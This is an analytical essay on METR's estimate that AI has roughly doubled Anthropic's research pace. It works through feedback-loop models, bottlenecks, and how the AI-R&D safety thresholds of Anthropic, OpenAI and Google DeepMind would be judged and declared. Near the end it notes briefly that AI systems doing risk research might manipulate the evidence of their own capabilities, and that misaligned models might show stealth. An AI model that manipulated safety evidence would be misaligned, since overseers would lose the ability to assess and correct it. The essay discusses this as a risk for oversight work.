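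The two explanations lead to different predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that the faster growth in time horizons will end in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning is a sizable part of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. If AI is the main cause, progress should instead keep speeding up as models improve, and OpenAI should also show a second break, provided its researchers get as much help from AI as Anthropic's do.

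### Evidence that could test METR's estimate

The most direct test would be a trial inside Anthropic. The company could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others and compare their progress. Delaying access would disrupt research less than removing AI altogether, but teams share code and ideas, so the measured difference would understate the model's effect.

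Comparing areas of research would take fewer resources. If AI is the cause, areas that rely heavily on it should have sped up more than areas that use it little, and the speedups should have come after researchers got access to each new model. But AI helps most with work that has a clear numerical result, and reinforcement learning also works best there, so those areas might have sped up even without AI's help.

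Evaluators can also estimate AI's contribution by subtracting what other inputs contributed from total progress. In its study of expenditure horizons, METR noted that crediting progress to AI requires estimating these other contributions. An evaluator would need to know how quickly research staff, experiment compute and data had grown, and how much each normally adds. The remaining progress would be an upper limit on AI's contribution, because it would also include lucky discoveries. METR had access to much of this information at Anthropic, including which staff were responsible for particular advances.

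### Redactions and Anthropic's response

Outsiders can't reproduce METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, it could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

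Even the full evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more, so METR said it wasn't confident in this finding. Readers can't check the analysis behind the finding because Anthropic redacted that too.

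Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

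The argument that disclosure would help competitors is reasonable, but a company preparing to sell shares has other motives for secrecy. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second group of evaluators see the same data and publish its own estimate of how much of the speedup AI caused. If two groups with different expectations reached similar figures, readers wouldn't need to rely as much on trust in either group.

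METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why access matters. It compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close to 2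 that guess was.

### Discoveries that anyone can count

Public records of discoveries avoid the problem of secrecy. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every public series they could find and looked for changes in slope. Discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count objectively. Optimizations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

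Optimization is the closest of the three to AI research, so its result is evidence against a large general speedup. But the data stop in August 2026 and include only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep a faster training method secret. Progress inside Anthropic could therefore be rapid even if the public series is flat. The counts also give minor and serious flaws the same weight, so a steeper slope in security doesn't mean the value of the discoveries has risen as fast as their number.

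A contest with a fixed goal makes attribution easier, because each improvement has a known size and a named contributor. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun in this way, classifying the contributions as human or AI and comparing them over time. Since each record multiplies the speed already reached, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. The records up to April 2026 made training 33 times as fast in total, according to The Decoder. A record that cut the time by 2% would account for

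$$\frac{\ln(1/0.98)}{\ln 33}\approx0.6\%$$

of all the progress. AI's small share of the progress so far is a better guide to its overall effect than a list of impressive cases such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, because reports of AI discoveries favour successes.

Classifying the records can still miss AI's help. The contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, so an AI system that helped people discard bad ideas faster could speed up the contest without being credited with a record.

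## Estimating the strength of the feedback loop

AI can double the speed of a company's research without causing progress to keep accelerating on its own. That happens only if each gain in capability helps researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition that evaluators could test. They roughly estimate that the feedback in 2026 is a little over half as strong as the condition requires.

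### The model

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles if new methods halve the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability, $C$, depends on $A$ and on training compute. The rate at which researchers improve $A$ is $\dot A$.

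Higher efficiency affects further improvement in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse because researchers have already made the easy ones. It also produces more capable models, which help with the research. Elasticities express the size of these effects, with $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ as the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. If $A$ rises by 1%, the direct effect changes $\dot A$ by $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ percent. Capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, and each percent of capability raises $\dot A$ by $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ percent. The total change is therefore

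$$\frac{d\log \dot A}{d\log A}=\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The proportional growth rate is $\dot A/A$. If $A$ rises by 1% and $\dot A$ by less than that, the ratio falls and progress slows. If $\dot A$ rises by more than 1%, progress speeds up. Acceleration therefore sustains itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

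with staff and compute held constant.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. If each 1% gain in capability adds 0.5% to the rate of improvement, the total effect is $0.3+0.5\times0.8=0.7$, and progress fades. If each 1% gain adds 1%, the total effect is $0.3+1.0\times0.8=1.1$, and progress sustains itself. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first one takes six months.

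| Total elasticity | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Even at 1.1, progress takes ten doublings, or nearly four years, to become twice as fast.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

To calibrate the model, Cunningham and colleagues add research effort, $R$, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the compute used for experiments. Capability now affects $\dot A$ by raising $R$. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition and dividing by what remains on the right gives

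$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling each year, so the return is $\ln 3/\ln 3=1$. This means companies have had to double their research effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

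The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Across models, scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), or 4.5 points for each doubling. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in compute, doubling efficiency also adds 4.5 points. With $C$ defined as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is then 6.5.

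There is almost no direct evidence on $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, so the researchers solve for the value it would need:

$$1\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times6.5>1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\varepsilon_{R,C}>\frac{1}{6.5}\approx0.15$$

Each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

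The 9% comes from comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift. Over 16 points, that works out to $\ln 4/16\approx0.09$ per point. The strength of the loop, which is the product of the three factors, is then about 0.56. At that strength, doubling efficiency would raise research effort about 1.5-fold, but effort would have to double to keep up the pace.

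In a research note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### How errors carry through

The fourfold uplift is self-reported and probably too high. If the true uplift was 2.5-fold, as Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code, each point added about 6% and the feedback loop's strength was 0.37. If it was 1.55-fold, as Redwood Research estimated, the loop's strength was 0.18.

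Uplift also applies only to people's work, but research needs compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}$. In this model, a fourfold uplift multiplies research output by only $4^{0.55}\approx2.1$, or about 5% per ECI point.

The estimate could also be too low, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the effect was probably growing. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview and roughly a sixfold gain with Mythos 5, which scored only 2.4 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. That would be $\ln 1.5/2.4\approx0.17$ per point, above the threshold. This evidence is weak, because the polls weren't directly comparable and 2.4 points is a small difference for such an index, but it shows that the average can't rule out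 a stronger loop now.

A uniform error in the size of ECI points would not change the estimate. If each point stood for twice as large a gain, the uplift per point would double and the points gained per unit of compute would halve. But if points near the top of the scale represent larger gains than points lower down, the errors don't cancel, because the slope of 6.5 comes from a wide range of models, while the uplift covers only the 16 points up to Opus 4.8. Staff also reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the estimate would fall from 9% to 8%.

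The conclusion depends even more on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate, which imply very different thresholds if research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% |
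| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same survey answers would imply that acceleration was already self-sustaining. But companies have been adding AI labour quickly, and if total research effort has recently grown more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

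Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ from spending. Older studies of the tradeoff between training and inference compute imply that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30% more copies of the same AI researcher. The effect on total effort is this percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. If inference makes up a tenth of spending, one point adds only 1.5 to 3% to total effort. Even at 30%, inference would have to make up at least half of spending to reach the threshold. No company publishes that share, but this method suggests a much weaker loop than the staff surveys do.

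A trial comparing two models would be better evidence than either method. METR's pilot study found that people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. If those models were, say, 8 points apart, each point would have added about 7% to speed on that task.

### What full automation would change

Other researchers ask what would happen if AI did all the research. Effort would then rise in proportion to efficiency, because doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The condition reduces to a return to research above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months,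 progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have depended on more compute. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true return could be higher. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution hadn't yet reached the threshold, but think it was probably getting close.

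*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating all research effort as interchangeable. Models that do so imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough growth in both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI work a given amount of compute produces. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more and more work as AI takes on new tasks. The tasks that still need people also limit overall progress, however efficient AI becomes at the rest.

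Acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

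The capability estimate looks too high. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and from how long METR's tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. With horizons doubling every 131 days, AI would automate more than 90% of the remaining work each year. But METR chose its tasks to test AI agents, not to represent how researchers spend their time. Anthropic rated AI as leading only 26% of its research work in August 2026, though AI may be capable of more work than a company lets it lead.

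### Bottlenecks

The elasticities can fall as AI improves, so a loop that sustains itself at first may later stop doing so. One reason is that some work, such as choosing research directions, may still need people. If AI does half of all research tasks instantly and research needs every task in fixed proportion, output can at most double. In Tadepalli's central case, where extra work on one task can partly make up for less of another, output could rise about sixfold.

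Compute for experiments is harder to assess. If labour can't replace it, ten times as many AI researchers would mostly wait for the same number of test runs. If researchers can choose experiments better or learn more from small ones, extra labour makes up for some of the shortage. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily, but in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, each is of limited use without the other. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the AI models, and nobody has good data on that.

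Better algorithms may also need more training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is $C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$, where $A$ is algorithm quality and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing. Past discoveries have helped most at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

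Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own training data where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and much of AI research can be checked this way. Biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. Training some models also currently takes three months or more, although companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

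Progress may also come in spurts if AI helps with only some of the algorithms. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one of them 10 times cheaper, the total cost falls to $0.5+0.05=0.55$ of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Making that step 100 times cheaper raises the gain to only 1.98-fold, because the other step now accounts for nearly all the cost. Some algorithms are also near a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

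Cheaper inference is another source of feedback, because it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In principle, this could push a company over the threshold even if better models alone didn't. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT study stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending.

More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which companies can spend on chips and data to relieve some shortages. This feedback is slower than the software loop because data centres take years to build, but it can make progress accelerate even when the software loop alone is too weak to do so.

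### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends only on narrow capabilities, meaning those that help AI systems improve algorithms. Broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, can improve much more slowly. Faster algorithmic progress also speeds up broad capabilities only if each gain in efficiency keeps helping them by about as much as before. The condition for broad capabilities, $C_2$, therefore has an extra term:

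$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\varepsilon_{C_1,A}+\frac{d\log\varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}>1$$

$C_1$ stands for narrow capabilities, and the last term measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the other terms add up to 1.1, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. If the benefit to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, the total is 0.9, and progress in broad capabilities slows. This could happen if models can learn to optimise code from automatic feedback but lack good training data for work that is harder to check.

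The distinction also affects the calibration because, as Anthropic's Model 2 suggests, a model can improve at research while its score on a general index barely changes. The gain per ECI point could then jump with no sign of it in past data. Narrow progress could also spread to other abilities. For example, an AI system that optimises training methods might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

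### Burtsev's criticality number

Burtsev derives nearly the same threshold from a different model. His criticality number, $\mathcal R_{AI}=\chi a/\sigma$, divides the research gain that survives into the next system, $\chi a$, by the rate at which further progress gets harder, $\sigma$. If we measure capability by the logarithm of efficiency, $\chi a$ corresponds to $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and $\sigma$ to $1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$. The two worked cases then have criticality numbers of $0.4/0.7\approx0.57$ and $0.8/0.7\approx1.14$, on the same sides of 1 as before.

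Burtsev's model also includes the delay, $\tau$, before an improvement helps researchers build the next system. When research is very fast, the effect of a small gain grows at a rate of at most $\ln\mathcal R_{AI}/\tau$. With a criticality number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, the effect can grow at most 1.2-fold each cycle, or 1.44-fold a year, however many chips the company adds. A three-month delay would raise that limit to about 2.1-fold a year.

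The criticality number can also fall as a research approach runs out of easy gains. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the approach's limit, and returns to about 0.75 at the halfway point. A new approach with more room for improvement could raise it again.

Sharing between companies adds to the feedback. Suppose each of two similar laboratories has a criticality number of 0.8 on its own, and discoveries from the other add 0.3. Neither laboratory's feedback loop would sustain itself alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. An estimate based only on Anthropic could miss feedback that passes through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs.

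Evaluators can't yet measure most of the inputs. Burtsev says that no direct estimates exist for $a$, $\chi$ or the relevant form of $\sigma$, so he chose values to illustrate different outcomes. The delay is the easiest to observe, because companies know when they finish a model and when researchers start using it. Estimating $a$ requires the same missing information as estimating $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, which is how much a better model improves later research. A trial that measured the effect on finished research would give the product $\chi a$, which is enough for the threshold. Separating the two would still help a company see whether its models or its review process is limiting progress.

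### Why progress can double without sustaining itself

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. This is compatible with a loop below the threshold because the company's staff and compute were still growing. Suppose the loop's strength is 0.5 and growth in these outside inputs would improve algorithms by 1% in some period. The resulting models help researchers find another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on:

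$$1+0.5+0.25+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.5}=2$$

Progress eventually stops accelerating and settles at twice the rate it would have without feedback. If the company then stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow. For example, if doubling research effort doubles the pace, each fourfold gain in efficiency would then halve the pace. With the value of 0.56 implied by the 9% estimate, the same formula gives a rate about 2.3 times as high as without feedback, so the calibration is compatible with even a large AI-driven speedup.

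Some of Anthropic's speedup may also have come directly from outside inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In his labour and compute model, if researchers become 1.9 times as productive and the company increases research compute by the same factor, progress also becomes 1.9 times as fast. With the productivity gain alone, progress would be only $1.9^{0.55}\approx1.4$ times as fast. Taking the extra compute into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

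The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, feedback that never reaches the threshold still shortens the time to the most advanced milestone from 96 years to 74. Evaluators would learn more by checking whether each additional ECI point raises research output by more than the last one did, and whether a company's progress holds up when its supply of new chips slows.

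## From measurements to decisions about safety thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. These thresholds are based on different quantities and baselines, so the same evidence could put one company over its threshold and leave another far below its own.

### What each threshold requires

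Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

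OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development if the model is Critical.

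Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | What would settle it |
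|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | What AI can do alone, and its cost | The whole research staff | Agents running the research without staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Rate of progress and its cause | The expected rate and the fastest past rate | A trend on a common scale, plus a test of AI's contribution |
| OpenAI, High | Uplift | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | A trial comparing AI with a human assistant |
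| OpenAI, Critical | What AI can do alone, or the rate of progress | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | Tests against top scientists, or the time between comparable generations |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of progress and its cause | Historical rates | A trend, plus a definition of "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | What AI can do alone, and its cost | A research team at Google | Agents replacing a real team for months |

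METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic, which Google DeepMind would probably count as substantial. It is borderline under Anthropic's policy and far below the fivefold pace at OpenAI's Critical level.

The available tests often measure something other than the quantity in the threshold. OpenAI's High level is about uplift, but the research tests it published for GPT-6 Astra score an agent working alone, so OpenAI has to assume how much such an agent would help a researcher. Google DeepMind's automation level is ambiguous because "any team" could mean at least one team, in which case automating the easiest team's work would be enough, or every team, which would require automating the hardest work as well.

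In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, the company's compute use and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in compute. Two such years in one would be worth an 81-fold increase. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the overall rate through better algorithms alone therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

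### The February report and its 16 respondents

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

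METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five people had first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and four ended up at "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the result towards lower risk.

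The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Staff were told that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. All 16 people would have chosen it whether they thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher was 40% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

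The argument also had a gap, because Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation, and AI could speed up progress dramatically before then. For example, it might do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research directions.

METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but agreed that the risk was very low. METR based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Much of this evidence appeared after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to decide whether to release the model.

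### From "not yet twice as fast" to a threshold met

The next risk report came out on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace.

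That comparison covers only part of the company's test, which also involves past rates of progress. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI restores it, research is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before. When Anthropic revised the policy in July, it decided that such a case wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

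METR judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, because the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to a section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but again affirmed that the risk was low. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so it was slightly out of date when it appeared. If progress has doubled in speed, a one-month delay leaves out as much progress as a two-month delay used to.

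On 2 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it might soon reach the threshold but hadn't found that any current model exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. METR published its estimate of 1.9 on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the threshold looked "already crossed". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another amended filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current models.

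Anthropic could declare the threshold met without claiming that progress had already doubled, because the policy only requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling.

### Why 1.9 can't settle whether progress has doubled

METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so the estimate is good evidence of some acceleration. But 2 is well inside the interval, so it can't establish whether the rate has doubled.

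A rough calculation shows how little it settles. We can treat the interval as a probability distribution, although strictly a confidence interval isn't one. If the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 40%. If the distribution is instead symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its centre is

$$\sqrt{1.5\times2.8}\approx2.05$$

and the chance is about 56%. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 makes the answer even less certain.

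The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Rule | Result for 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| Declare a doubling only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not met |
| Declare a doubling if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not met |
| Declare a doubling unless the whole interval is below 2 | Met |

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which rule to use. OpenAI has used the terms of the last rule to report a cybersecurity result. After tests and expert assessments of a new model, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

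Waiting for more data would help only if the true figure is far from 2. If new models keep appearing at the same rate, the error in a fitted slope is roughly proportional to $T^{-1.5}$, where $T$ is the length of the period. METR's interval is about ±0.65 and is based on about a year of faster progress. To distinguish 1.9 from 2, Anthropic would have to narrow it to ±0.1, which would require a period $6.5^{2/3}\approx3.5$ times as long, or about three and a half years of data. The rate would almost certainly change in that time. If the true figure were 2.5, two or three more months would be enough. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the uncertainty in the earlier rate, which new models can't reduce.

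The choice of baseline matters as much as the interval. METR compared recent progress with the trend before October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires a doubling relative to both the fastest sustained progress and the rate expected without AI. If the fastest three-generation stretch was 20% faster than the trend, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes $1.9/1.2\approx1.6$. If progress would have slowed without AI, measuring against the expected rate could raise the result above 2, but the requirement would still not be met because the first comparison gives only 1.6.

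### The costs of declaring too early or too late

A company doesn't need to be sure that it has crossed a threshold before it acts. Suppose that a false alarm costs $E$, that missing a real crossing costs $L$, and that the chance of a crossing is $p$. Declaring has the lower expected cost if

$$pL>(1-p)E,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{E}{E+L}$$

If missing a threshold crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should declare a crossing once the chance that one has happened exceeds 20%. If the chance is 40%, declaring a crossing is worthwhile if a false alarm is less than two thirds as bad as a missed crossing.

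The harm could be severe if a company recognizes too late that its model has crossed a safety threshold. Someone who stole the model could use it to develop more powerful ones. By then, AI systems might also be doing much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's policy warns that these systems might be able to manipulate this evidence, which could make it harder for the company to discover its mistake.

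Declaring too early that a system has crossed a threshold also has drawbacks. For its automation level, Google DeepMind recommends security strong enough to resist some of the most capable attackers, and accepts that this could slow innovation substantially. Staff who work on unnecessary safeguards can't work on other risks. A false alarm may also make people take the next warning less seriously. Anthropic adds that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

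Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level. Under the current version, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, run systematic alignment assessments and pursue ambitious security research. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Declaring a threshold crossed on uncertain evidence is therefore more reasonable, but the declaration also provides less protection than a pause would.

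The cost formula treats a threshold as either crossed or not, though the danger is nearly the same at 1.9 as at 2.1. A company could reduce its losses from measurement errors by adding safeguards in stages. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Google DeepMind already has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, at which it begins periodically assessing the risk from misaligned models.

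### Safety margins and forecasts

Safeguards take time to build, so a company that starts only after crossing a threshold will be unprotected for a while. Suppose the acceleration factor grows by 5% a month and the safeguards take six months. To have them ready when the factor reaches 2, the company has to start when it is

$$\frac{2}{1.05^6}\approx1.5$$

If the factor grows by 10% a month, it has to start at about 1.1, when the acceleration is barely detectable. The right margin therefore depends on a forecast of how fast the factor will grow.

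Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer, because the company had no method for predicting it with confidence. In October 2024, Anthropic removed the fixed number and asked instead for informal estimates of how further development would affect the results.

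Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds as a safety buffer, meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, but the company may move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Some flexibility makes sense, since a badly chosen threshold would otherwise trigger an alert for every new model. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a badly chosen threshold or ignoring a valid warning.

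Forecasts can give a company more warning, which is the main argument for the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy, but they are also easier to get wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Both underestimated the acceleration, which is the more dangerous kind of error and supports a larger margin.

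Anthropic's wording also has no time limit, so it could cover a doubling expected next month or one expected in ten years. A more useful rule would specify a period and a probability, such as a 25% chance of a doubling within six months. The company could publish its predicted scores for future models, with dates, so that outsiders could later check their accuracy. Anthropic already makes such forecasts and showed METR some of them during the autumn assessment.

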